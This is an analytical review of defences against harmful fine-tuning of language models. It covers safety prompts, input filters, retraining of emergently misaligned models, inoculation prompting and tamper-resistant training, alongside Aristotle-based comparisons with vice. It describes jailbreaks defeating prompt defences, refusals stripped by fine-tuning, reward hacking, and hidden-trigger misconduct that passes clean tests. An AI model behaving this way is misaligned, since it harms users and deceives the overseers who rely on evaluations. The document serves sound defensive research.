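The simplest prompt-level defence is a safety instruction in the system prompt. Meta wrote one for Llama 2, instructing the model to be helpful and honest and to avoid harmful or illegal content. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two variations. A self-reminder puts safety text after the user's message as well as before it. An in-context defence adds an example of a harmful request followed by a safe reply. Some systems search a collection for the examples closest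 to the user's request, but Lin and colleagues warn that unsafe content in an example can also steer the model towards unsafe replies.

Other defences work on the request itself. Some jailbreaks depend on a string of odd text that stops working if a few characters change, so an operator can disrupt them by adding random noise to the input. An intent check has the model work out the purpose of a request before answering it. Input screening uses a filter, often a separate model trained to recognize harmful requests, to decide whether a request reaches the main model.

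| Defence | What it does | Works only if the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction | States a rule before the request | Gives such rules some weight |
| Reminder | Repeats the rule after the request | Tends to refuse but can lose track of the rule |
| Example refusals | Adds a harmful request and a safe reply | Continues the pattern |
| Intent check | Has the model identify the purpose first | Refuses once it has identified a harmful purpose |
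| Rewording | Disrupts the text that carries a jailbreak | Would refuse the plain request |
| Input screening | Blocks requests that look harmful | Behaves well on the requests that get through |

All of these except screening leave the decision to the model. They also sometimes fail on models that nobody has tampered with. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five defences on small open models, including a system prompt, an input filter and a step where the model reviews its own answer. The defences stopped straightforward attacks, but long, reasoning-heavy prompts consistently got through.

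### What the prompt cannot change

In the earlier notation, *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message, and harmful fine-tuning changes the weights from θ to θ + Δθ. If an operator then adds a safety instruction, which turns *s* into *s*′, the probability of an answer *a* becomes

p(*a* | *s*′, *u*; θ + Δθ)

The instruction has changed the prompt, but Δθ is still there. The instruction also has no fixed strength of its own, because the weights determine how the model responds to it. Let *r* be the log-odds of refusal, which is the logarithm of the chance that the model refuses divided by the chance that it doesn't. The value of the instruction is the amount it adds:

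E(θ) = *r*(*s*′, *u*; θ) − *r*(*s*, *u*; θ)

A developer who tests the instruction on the original model measures E(θ). The instruction's effect on the fine-tuned model is E(θ + Δθ), which could be smaller, zero or negative.

This doesn't prove that every prompt must fail. An instruction to answer every message with "I cannot help" might get refusals from any model that still follows instructions, though it would also block harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe. But even a prompt that worked perfectly would not change the weights. When someone removes the prompt, the fine-tuned model goes back to complying with harmful requests, just as a jailbroken model normally goes back to refusing them in a new conversation.

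Aristotle's claim that weak-willed people are easier to dissuade than vicious ones rests on a similar difference. A reminder depends on a starting point that only the weak-willed person still has. If a manager puts up a sign saying that lethal doses kill, the worn-down pharmacist may find it easier to resist the next bullying customer, but the uncaring pharmacist learns nothing new from it and carries on.

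The uncaring pharmacist might still obey a sign that said "No sales without a second signature" to keep the job. Aristotle allows that fear can restrain people whom argument doesn't move. Likewise, a model that gives no weight to harm might still refuse a request because it follows instructions in its system prompt. So the comparison with vice gives us reason to expect that appeals to harm will lose their force, but not that the model will ignore its prompt altogether.

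Fine-tuned models are still sensitive to their prompts. Li and colleagues found that paraphrasing a prompt, or adding a random token to the end, could change how an emergently misaligned model behaved. This sensitivity doesn't always help. Dubiński and colleagues found that after some kinds of fine-tuning, harmless system prompts can bring out misconduct.

Obedience to the system prompt is not a secure substitute for good values. Training on harmful requests and compliant answers rewards the model for doing what the user asks, even when a safety instruction forbids it. Fine-tuning can also damage the model's general ability to follow instructions, as it did in one of Halloran's Llama models.

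### An example in log-odds

An example with invented numbers can show how much depends on the state of the weights. If the log-odds of refusal are *r*, the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), so log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. Suppose a safety instruction adds 3 to an intact model's log-odds of refusing a certain harmful request.

| Model | Prompt | Log-odds of refusal | Chance of refusal |
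|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Plain request | 4 | 98% |
| Intact | Jailbreak | −2 | 12% |
| Intact | Jailbreak and instruction | 1 | 73% |
| Harmfully fine-tuned | Plain request | −5 | 0.7% |
| Harmfully fine-tuned | Instruction that keeps its force (3) | −2 | 12% |
| Harmfully fine-tuned | Instruction that has lost most of its force (0.5) | −4.5 | 1% |
| Mildly eroded | Plain request | 1 | 73% |
| Mildly eroded | Instruction that keeps its force (3) | 4 | 98% |

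The instruction can fail on the harmfully fine-tuned model for two reasons. First, the model has moved so far from refusing that it still complies 88% of the time with the instruction at full strength. Second, the training may also have weakened the instruction's effect, in which case adding it changes almost nothing. The mildly eroded model starts at the level the jailbroken model reached with the instruction, and the same 3 points return it to normal.

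Measurements on real models suggest that the invented fall of 9 points, from 4 to −5, is large but possible. Tian and colleagues estimated how likely five models were to open an answer with a refusal. Before harmful fine-tuning, the probabilities ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 (log-odds of about 0.1 to 2.4). Afterwards, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.07 (log-odds of about −3.5 to −2.6). An instruction that adds 3 to the log-odds would bring such models back to a refusal rate of roughly 40% to 60% if it kept its full force, so whether it did would matter a great deal for them.

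Leong and colleagues found a larger shift in Llama 2 after training it on ten harmful answers. A model scores each possible next token, and the difference between two tokens' scores is the log-odds of one against the other. The scores of common refusal openings, such as "Sorry", fell by 7.0 on average, while those of common compliant openings rose by 4.1. The log-odds of a typical refusal opening against a typical compliant one therefore fell by about 11. They fell by about 8 in the version trained to take on a new, obedient identity. Both figures somewhat overstate the general change, because the averages include only openings whose scores moved by more than 1.

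### Safety prompts after harmful fine-tuning

Few experiments have measured how a safety prompt affects a harmfully fine-tuned model. Most researchers who test prompt-level defences use intact models, as Jaiswal and colleagues did, and most work on harmful fine-tuning concerns defences that change the training. Leong and colleagues ran the most direct test, but only on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

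The researchers tested whether their two fine-tuned versions could finish refusals begun by the original model. They placed the first part of each refusal at the start of the fine-tuned model's answer and let the model continue. Even with 50 tokens of the refusal supplied, unsafe answers were still about half as common as with none. The version with the new identity did worse than the version trained on harmful answers. The researchers then added Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2, which helped both versions somewhat, but they describe the improvement as very limited.

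This is evidence that the instruction had lost much of its effect, though the test was unusual. The researchers measured how well the models completed refusals already under way, and didn't report how often the safety prompt made them refuse plain requests. The prompt had a better chance of working with half a refusal already written than it would in ordinary use, so the weak result is stronger evidence.

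Harmful fine-tuning seems to change more than the opening of an answer. In experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, starting with a stock refusal cut the harmful answers of Llama 2's base version by at least three quarters. In the harmfully fine-tuned models, a borrowed refusal cut them by only about half. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different requests and judges, but it suggests that the fine-tuning also weakened the tendency, learned in pre-training, to keep declining after a refusal.

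Safety prompts may fail because the fine-tuned model's upper layers override them. Earlier research cited by Leong and colleagues found that safety prompts work by shifting the model's activity on a harmful request along the refusal direction. In both fine-tuned versions, the upper layers boosted compliant openings so strongly that they overwhelmed the signals from lower layers. Leong and colleagues therefore suspect that methods which steer a model's activity towards safe behaviour will work less well on such models. The same would apply to safety prompts if they work through the same pattern.

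### Safety prompts after harmless fine-tuning

Prompts work much better when the fine-tuning was well meant. Lyu and colleagues studied the case of developers who want to teach a model a harmless skill and keep it safe. They fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on school mathematics problems, with or without Meta's safety prompt in every training example. They then tested it on 400 harmful requests, also with or without the prompt. GPT-4 graded the answers on a five-point scale, and they counted those that received the worst grade.

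| Safety prompt during fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Worst-grade answers | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.4 |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.0 |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.5 |

Without the safety prompt, the original model gave worst-grade answers to 2.75% of the requests and scored 20.3 in mathematics. Fine-tuning therefore eroded its safety, but adding the prompt afterwards brought the rate below that of the original model, with a slightly lower mathematics score. A self-reminder reduced the rate further, to 0.17%, and an example refusal reduced it to 0.42%. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. After fine-tuning without the safety prompt, adding it lowered the rate from 22.75% to 4.50%.

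These models are like the mildly eroded model in the invented example. They still refused most harmful requests without the prompt, so the prompt could strengthen an existing tendency to refuse.

The two versions of Llama 2 also show how the same text can affect different weights differently. Adding the safety prompt raised the log-odds of avoiding a worst-grade answer from 2.1 to 4.5 for the version trained without it, but lowered them from 2.6 to 1.5 for the version trained with it. The prompt's wording and the mathematics problems were the same in both cases. Lyu and colleagues had expected that any harmful compliance the model picked up would appear most readily when the prompt matched the one used in training, but they say they still have quite a limited understanding of the effect. Switching to a differently worded safety prompt didn't fully solve the problem.

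A developer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can therefore get protection from a safety prompt if the prompt was not part of the training. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) suggests that this should work fairly widely. The paper studies how safety changes as a model's weights change, and calls the region around the original weights where the model stays safe its "safety basin". Llama 2's default system prompt improved safety across the models tested, and safety prompts optimized for one model also helped the others inside the basin. A model that answers nearly every harmful request is well outside any such region, so these results give little reason to expect a safety prompt to work after harmful fine-tuning.

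### Whoever holds the weights can delete the instruction

Even a safety prompt that restored every refusal in every fine-tuned model wouldn't stop someone who had downloaded an open-weight model and trained it to help with crimes. That person controls the prompt and would leave the safety text out.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* that however safe a model is in use, it is fundamentally unsafe if people can easily remove its safeguards. They consider two kinds of attacker. One has the weights, through an open release or theft, and can change both the model's training and how it runs. The other can only pay a company to fine-tune a model that the company keeps. The company could then put its own instruction in front of every prompt, and the customer couldn't delete it, but whether the instruction worked would depend on how the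 fine-tuned model responded to it.

A safety prompt can fail because the model no longer responds to it or because a user deletes it. Only the first kind of failure bears on the comparison with vice, because it is evidence about the model's dispositions. Deletion is the user's choice, and it would also defeat a prompt that had been restraining a weak-willed model or correcting a deceived model's false belief.

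The developers in the study by Lyu and colleagues also hold the weights, or at least control the service, and could delete the safety prompt at any time. They keep it because they want the model to be safe. Prompt-level defences are therefore most useful when the person in control means well and the damage is slight, and neither is typically true of harmful fine-tuning.

### A check outside the model's values

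Input screening is the exception among these defences because the main model doesn't have to agree with the filter. It is the locked cabinet, or a second pharmacist who must approve each sale. Suppose a separate filter catches a share *c* of harmful requests, and the model helps with a share *h* of those that get through. The overall rate of harmful help is

(1 − *c*) *h*

which can't exceed 1 − *c*, however bad the model has become. Fine-tuning can push *h* up to 1, but it has no effect on *c*, because the filter has its own weights.

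*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that lies partly inside the model. A small side network, 3% to 4% of the size of the fine-tuned model, reads the model's internal activity on each prompt and scores the prompt for harm from 0 to 1. If the score is too high, the system refuses. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual. To get a side network for each fine-tuned model without training a new one, the researchers run 50 sample prompts through the model, average its activity in each layer, and feed the averages to another network, which produces the side network's weights in a single pass.

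The researchers built HyperSafe from models fine-tuned on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on four others, then repeated this with two other splits of the data. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the rate of harmful answers, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, to between 19% and 31%. HyperSafe brought the rate below 1% for every test model. Accuracy on the models' own tasks fell by less than a point on average, though one Llama model's accuracy at sorting news stories fell 3.5 points because the filter blocked some harmless prompts.

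Meta's Llama Guard 4, a completely separate filter, missed 6.5% and 6.7% of the harmful requests on two of the three sets. It missed 53.6% on the third, but HyperSafe had an advantage there because it had trained on other items from the same collection. By the formula above, if Llama Guard 4 screened the requests in the first set, even a model that helped with everything it received would give harmful help at most 6.5% of the time. With a safety instruction, the harmfully fine-tuned model in the invented example still helped at least 88% of the time.

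HyperSafe was tested on models fine-tuned on harmless tasks such as answering quiz questions, so its results don't establish that it would work after harmful fine-tuning. Because its side network reads the fine-tuned model's own activity, its accuracy could depend on how the training changed that activity. Some evidence is encouraging. The harmfulness scores behind Latent Guard barely moved after harmful fine-tuning, and Leong and colleagues found that probes of the 14th to 16th layers stayed accurate in both of their fine-tuned versions. They suggest using such probes as detectors. But the models that Kabir and Tiganj trained to imitate harmful answers became much worse at judging harm, and a filter that relied on their activity might also fail. HyperSafe's preparation never included harmful fine-tuning, and HyperSafe did considerably worse when the researchers left out another whole category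 of fine-tuning, instruction-following.

Someone who has the weights can run the model without either sort of filter, just as they can run it without the safety instruction. Screening therefore suits a company that hosts fine-tuned models for its customers, but does little about models that people run on their own machines.

Screening the input also works only when the request itself is harmful. That is true of a refusal-stripped model, but an emergently misaligned one may give a harmful answer to an innocent question, which an accurate filter would let through. To catch that answer, the operator would have to screen the model's output as well.

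## How the change begins and whether it can be reversed

A safety prompt doesn't change a fine-tuned model's weights, but further training can, sometimes very quickly. This is a problem for the comparison with vice, because Aristotle calls the vicious person who feels no regret incurable. Another problem is that people usually become vicious through years of their own choices, whereas someone else can give a model bad dispositions in minutes.

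### Responsibility for one's own character

In Book 3, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people are responsible for their vices because they are responsible for the acts that produced them. Someone who keeps cheating becomes unjust, and someone who spends their time drinking becomes intemperate, much as athletes improve at an event by practising it. He thinks only a senseless person could fail to realize this, so people who know that cheating will make them unjust, and cheat anyway, become unjust voluntarily.

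People who made themselves unjust can't necessarily stop being unjust whenever they like. Aristotle compares them to a patient who ignored the doctor and now can't get well just by wishing to, and to someone who has dropped a stone down a hole, because the outcome was up to them only at the start.

Aristotle considers the objection that people pursue whatever appears good to them, and that their character determines what appears good. He replies that if people are somehow responsible for their character, they are also somehow responsible for how things appear to them. But he later calls this responsibility partial. He says we control the beginning of our dispositions but don't notice their gradual growth, as with an illness.

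None of this applies to a fine-tuned model, which did not choose its training examples and had no earlier chance to avoid them. Reinforcement learning comes a little closer, because the model learns from its own attempts. The models that became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks resemble Aristotle's example of becoming unjust by cheating, but developers chose the tasks and the rewards. Aristotle says we blame a person who went blind through drink and pity one blinded by a wound, and the model's case looks more like the second.

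Aristotle also discusses people who did not bring their condition on themselves. In Book 7, chapter 5, he describes desires that come from disease, from madness, or from habits formed by people who suffered sexual abuse from childhood. One of his examples is a person who feared a weasel because of a disease. He places these conditions beyond the limits of vice. He counts only wickedness on the human level as wickedness without qualification, and calls the rest "inhuman" or "morbid."

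By this standard, a model that other people have made bad would have at most a morbid form of vice. But many of the chapter's examples are also bizarre, such as eating earth or human flesh, and Aristotle says that every excessive form of folly, cowardice or bad temper is inhuman or morbid. It is hard to tell how much the classification depends on where a desire came from and how much on how strange it is.

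The broader definition of vice, which covers the uncaring pharmacist, does not depend on where a person's values came from. Anyone who prefers Aristotle's full sense of the word can still say that the model resembles a vicious person in its present dispositions, though not in its history.

### A killer's values overnight

Philosophers have argued at length about a human case that is much closer to fine-tuning. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, quote two examples from Alfred Mele. In one, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, but was not wholeheartedly behind it. He freely set out to become wholehearted, succeeded, and has now killed a homeless man.

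Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's but leaves her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him that afternoon.

Many people blame Chuck but not Sally, although their values are now much the same. Mele agrees with them. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, argues that an agent is not responsible for an act if four things are true:

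1. For years, the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The agent was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, which the agent neither consented to nor was responsible for, suddenly made the act attractive.
4. As a result, the agent either could not bring themselves to do otherwise, or could do so only because of values that the manipulation had produced.

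Sally meets all four conditions. A fine-tuned model meets something like the third, but not the second, because developers trained its earlier good dispositions into it. Mele's principle therefore doesn't excuse the model. It doesn't make the model blameworthy either, since it only gives conditions under which an agent is *not* responsible, and there may be other grounds for excuse.

Even before harmful fine-tuning, a safety-trained model is somewhat like Ernie, whose case De Marco and Cyr also take from Mele. A goddess creates a fertilized egg, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who performs a certain act thirty years later. Nobody ever replaces Ernie's values, yet many people think he is less than fully responsible for the act. After harmful fine-tuning, the model is also like Sally.

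De Marco and Cyr describe another woman, Natalie, whose values are changed in the same way as Sally's, but by a freak electromagnetic storm. If Natalie is not to blame, the excuse can't depend on a manipulator. A model that loses its refusals because of well-meant, harmless training data is in a position similar to Natalie's.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that this kind of history is irrelevant to responsibility. If a person acts on a desire and is wholeheartedly behind it, "it really does not matter how he got that way". In a passage that Mele quotes, Frankfurt adds that the person's desires and attitudes must be fairly well integrated, since otherwise they are not genuinely the person's own.

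On this view, Sally seems to be responsible for the killing. Wenzel, in a review of Mele's *Manipulated Agents*, suggests avoiding this conclusion by saying that Sally is not herself that day and so does not really identify with the desire. Wenzel doesn't know whether Frankfurt would have accepted this.

Frankfurt's requirement would also distinguish between fine-tuned models. The GPT-4.1 models trained on incorrect trivia described themselves much as they behaved, so their dispositions were fairly well integrated. Models that do harm but describe themselves as well behaved would be less likely to meet the requirement.

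Mele and Frankfurt disagree about whether history matters to blame, but both can accept that by the afternoon Sally has a killer's values and is a danger to her neighbours. Whether someone has bad values is a separate question from whether they are to blame for them. The way a model acquired its dispositions may be a good reason to blame the person who trained it rather than the model, but it is no reason to deny that the model's functional values are bad.

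### Retraining a misaligned model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, with a score of 0.5% after the same number of steps.

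On a wider set of tests, retraining made all the bad behaviours less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from a different field may mainly suppress the broad misconduct, while good examples from the same field do more to reverse the original training.

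In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante and colleagues had less success when they retrained their misaligned GPT-4.1 models on correct answers to the same trivia questions, or on secure code. The table gives average harmfulness scores across three model sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Measure | Original | After wrong trivia | Retrained on correct trivia | After insecure code | Retrained on secure code |
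|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-assessment as harmful | Near 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

With both kinds of data, retraining undid less than half of the rise in harmful answers. Results varied with model size. Harmful answers from the full-size trivia model fell from 0.80 to 0.18, close to the original level, but the smallest model trained on insecure code was slightly more harmful after retraining (0.23) than before (0.21).

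The retrained trivia models nearly always picked the harmless option when asked which they preferred, yet they still gave many harmful answers. This looks like a shift from vice to weakness of will, though the 800 correct answers may mainly have taught the models to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question, and the worst-of-ten scoring may again exaggerate how often they gave harmful answers.

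Even if retraining fully restored the model, that would not show that the comparison with vice was mistaken. Aristotle denies that repentance or argument can cure vice, but retraining relies on neither. It changes the weights directly. Mele's psychologists could likewise have changed Sally back the following night, and she would still have had a killer's values in the meantime. The closest thing to retraining in Aristotle is the slow formation of habits.

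A model's disposition can be stable enough to count as a value even if someone with access to the weights can remove it quickly and easily. A functional value has to be stable across situations, and because the weights don't change from one conversation to the next, a disposition can operate in nearly all of them.

### Clean tests and hidden triggers

A retrained model can pass general tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its bad training. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. On the eight standard questions, about 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and it scored close to the original model on a truthfulness test. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, 0.41% were misaligned, nearly all on two of the questions.

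Retraining left only a small amount of misconduct, far less than mixing the good and bad examples together did. When insecure code made up 20% of a mixed training set, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time under the same system prompt. Some misconduct remained even at 5%. On individual questions, more insecure code sometimes led to less misconduct, so developers can't assume that a smaller share of bad data is always safer.

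Retraining can also leave much of the misconduct in place. Dubiński and colleagues summarize a study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The models' misconduct disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad examples teach a model two tendencies, one to misbehave in general and one to misbehave when certain cues are present. Both reduce the loss on the training examples. Good examples without those cues can then remove the general tendency but leave much of the cue-dependent one in place. When the cues reappear, the misconduct that returns is broad. For example, a coding prompt can bring out harmful advice or extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code.

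A little arithmetic shows how a general test can miss this. Let *q* be the share of conversations that contain a cue, *m*₁ the rate of misconduct in those conversations, and *m*₀ the rate in all others. The overall rate is

*q* *m*₁ + (1 − *q*) *m*₀

A test without cues measures only *m*₀. Suppose *m*₀ is zero, *m*₁ is 25%, and one conversation in a hundred contains a cue. The model would pass the test perfectly but misbehave in 2,500 of every million conversations. (Ordinary conversations would probably produce less misconduct than this, because researchers choose test questions that tend to provoke it.)

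A developer who calls a model cured should therefore say which contexts the tests covered, and should include some that resemble the bad training. A developer who knows the training data can do this, but someone who downloads a model fine-tuned by strangers is unlikely to guess which cues trigger the bad behavior, and searching for them all may not be practical.

Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature linked to toxic characters became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models' misalignment scores were still zero. A developer could check whether such a feature has returned to its normal level after retraining, but this check might also miss a feature that activates only in response to a cue.

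### An instruction used only during training

Developers can also try to limit what a model learns from bad examples. One method is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a short instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait. The developer removes the instruction when training ends.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they told the model in every training example that it always speaks Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

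The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on unpopular tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, all of which normally produce some broad misconduct. Including an instruction during training that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated this misconduct. However, the inoculated models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction, so a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

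The researchers think this happens because the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model gives a malicious token a probability of 0.02, which adds about 3.9 to the loss. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only about 0.7. Because the instruction already accounts for the answer, training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. Similarly, a poker player can bluff every week without becoming a liar, because bluffing is part of the game.

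Two experiments support this explanation. In one, an instruction that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention any errors in the code gave no protection. In the other, the researchers first taught a small model to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Instructions that relied on such associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before.

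Inoculation prompting may sound like a safety prompt, but the two act at different stages. Training with an inoculation instruction *s*ᵢ searches for the change in the weights that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ −log p(*a* | *s*ᵢ, *u*; θ + Δθ)

An inoculation prompt is present during fine-tuning, so it affects the weight change Δθ, and its effect lasts after the developer removes it. A safety prompt is added once Δθ is already fixed, and its protection ends when the developer deletes it. Developers use a safety prompt to forbid misconduct, whereas an inoculation prompt invites it, and an inoculated model behaves best after that prompt is removed.

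Putting the training instruction back can restore the misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of those answers. They then trained ten inoculated versions with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Four never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, and three others did so at most 1% of the time. The rate was nearly 100% when the instruction was restored, and it was also substantial when the models were told never to adopt unexpected characters.

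*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible reason why such different prompts work. In two sizes of Qwen model, the prompts that best revived a suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state close to its state during the inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted this revival better than similarity of wording did, though the evidence is only correlational.

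Newer versions of the method have not fully confined the bad conduct to its intended trigger. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied the conduct to an invented token, but prompts that replaced the token with ordinary English words, or denied that it applied, often still brought out misconduct. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) used a password. The correct password produced more misalignment than the wrong ones, but some misalignment appeared with every password tested and also without a password.

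Inoculation may also involve a trade-off. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions inoculate better if they bring out the unwanted trait more strongly before training. But a small study by Bejjani, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, found that the instructions that protected best also became the strongest triggers after training.

Realistic training conditions seem to reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers, then tested it with the inoculation prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, a similar rate fell from 18.4% after ordinary training to 3.1% when the examples included written reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used both a model's own attempts and written reasoning, reported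 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. They also reported that Anthropic had begun to use it in training Claude.

### Making safety training harder to remove

It would be better still if bad examples could not remove a model's good dispositions. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to protect those dispositions during fine-tuning, with mixed results.

Some researchers add a penalty to the loss whenever training moves the model towards misconduct. Nadaf describes two such penalties that failed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalized internal features linked to misalignment, but training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data. Chen and colleagues (2025) penalized movement along the direction for a bad trait, but the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf's own method, which instead removes the persona subspace from the model's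 activity, still worked after a second pass.

Dubiński and colleagues summarize a comparison by Kaczér and colleagues (2026), which found that the best protection was to mix in ordinary instruction-following examples that a well-behaved model would be likely to produce and a misaligned one would not. Because this is a form of dilution, Dubiński and colleagues warn that it could hide misconduct until certain cues appear instead of preventing it. Azarbal and colleagues (2026) instead collect answers that a model gives when told not to misbehave, then train it to give the same answers when told that misbehaviour is allowed, so it learns to behave well even when its instructions don't require it to.

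All these methods work only if whoever runs the training cooperates. A safeguard against someone who downloads an open-weight model has to be built into the weights before release.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out the conditions that a safeguard against such attacks would have to meet, the most important of which is resistance. Let *f*(*t*) be a measure of the model's harmfulness after *t* steps of harmful training, and φ the highest level that the developer will accept. Under strong resistance, *f*(*t*) never rises above φ, however long the training lasts. Under weak resistance, it stays below φ for a limited number of steps, which the developer tries to make larger than an attacker can run.

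The safeguard must also leave the model's other abilities intact and work against harmful examples that the developer has never seen. Ideally, people could still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, because otherwise well-meaning users would have a reason to remove the safeguard. Rosati and colleagues recommend testing a safeguard with large amounts of harmful data and a wide range of training settings, including attacks designed by someone who knows how it works. A safeguard that survives only a weak attack may make a successful attack harder without preventing it.
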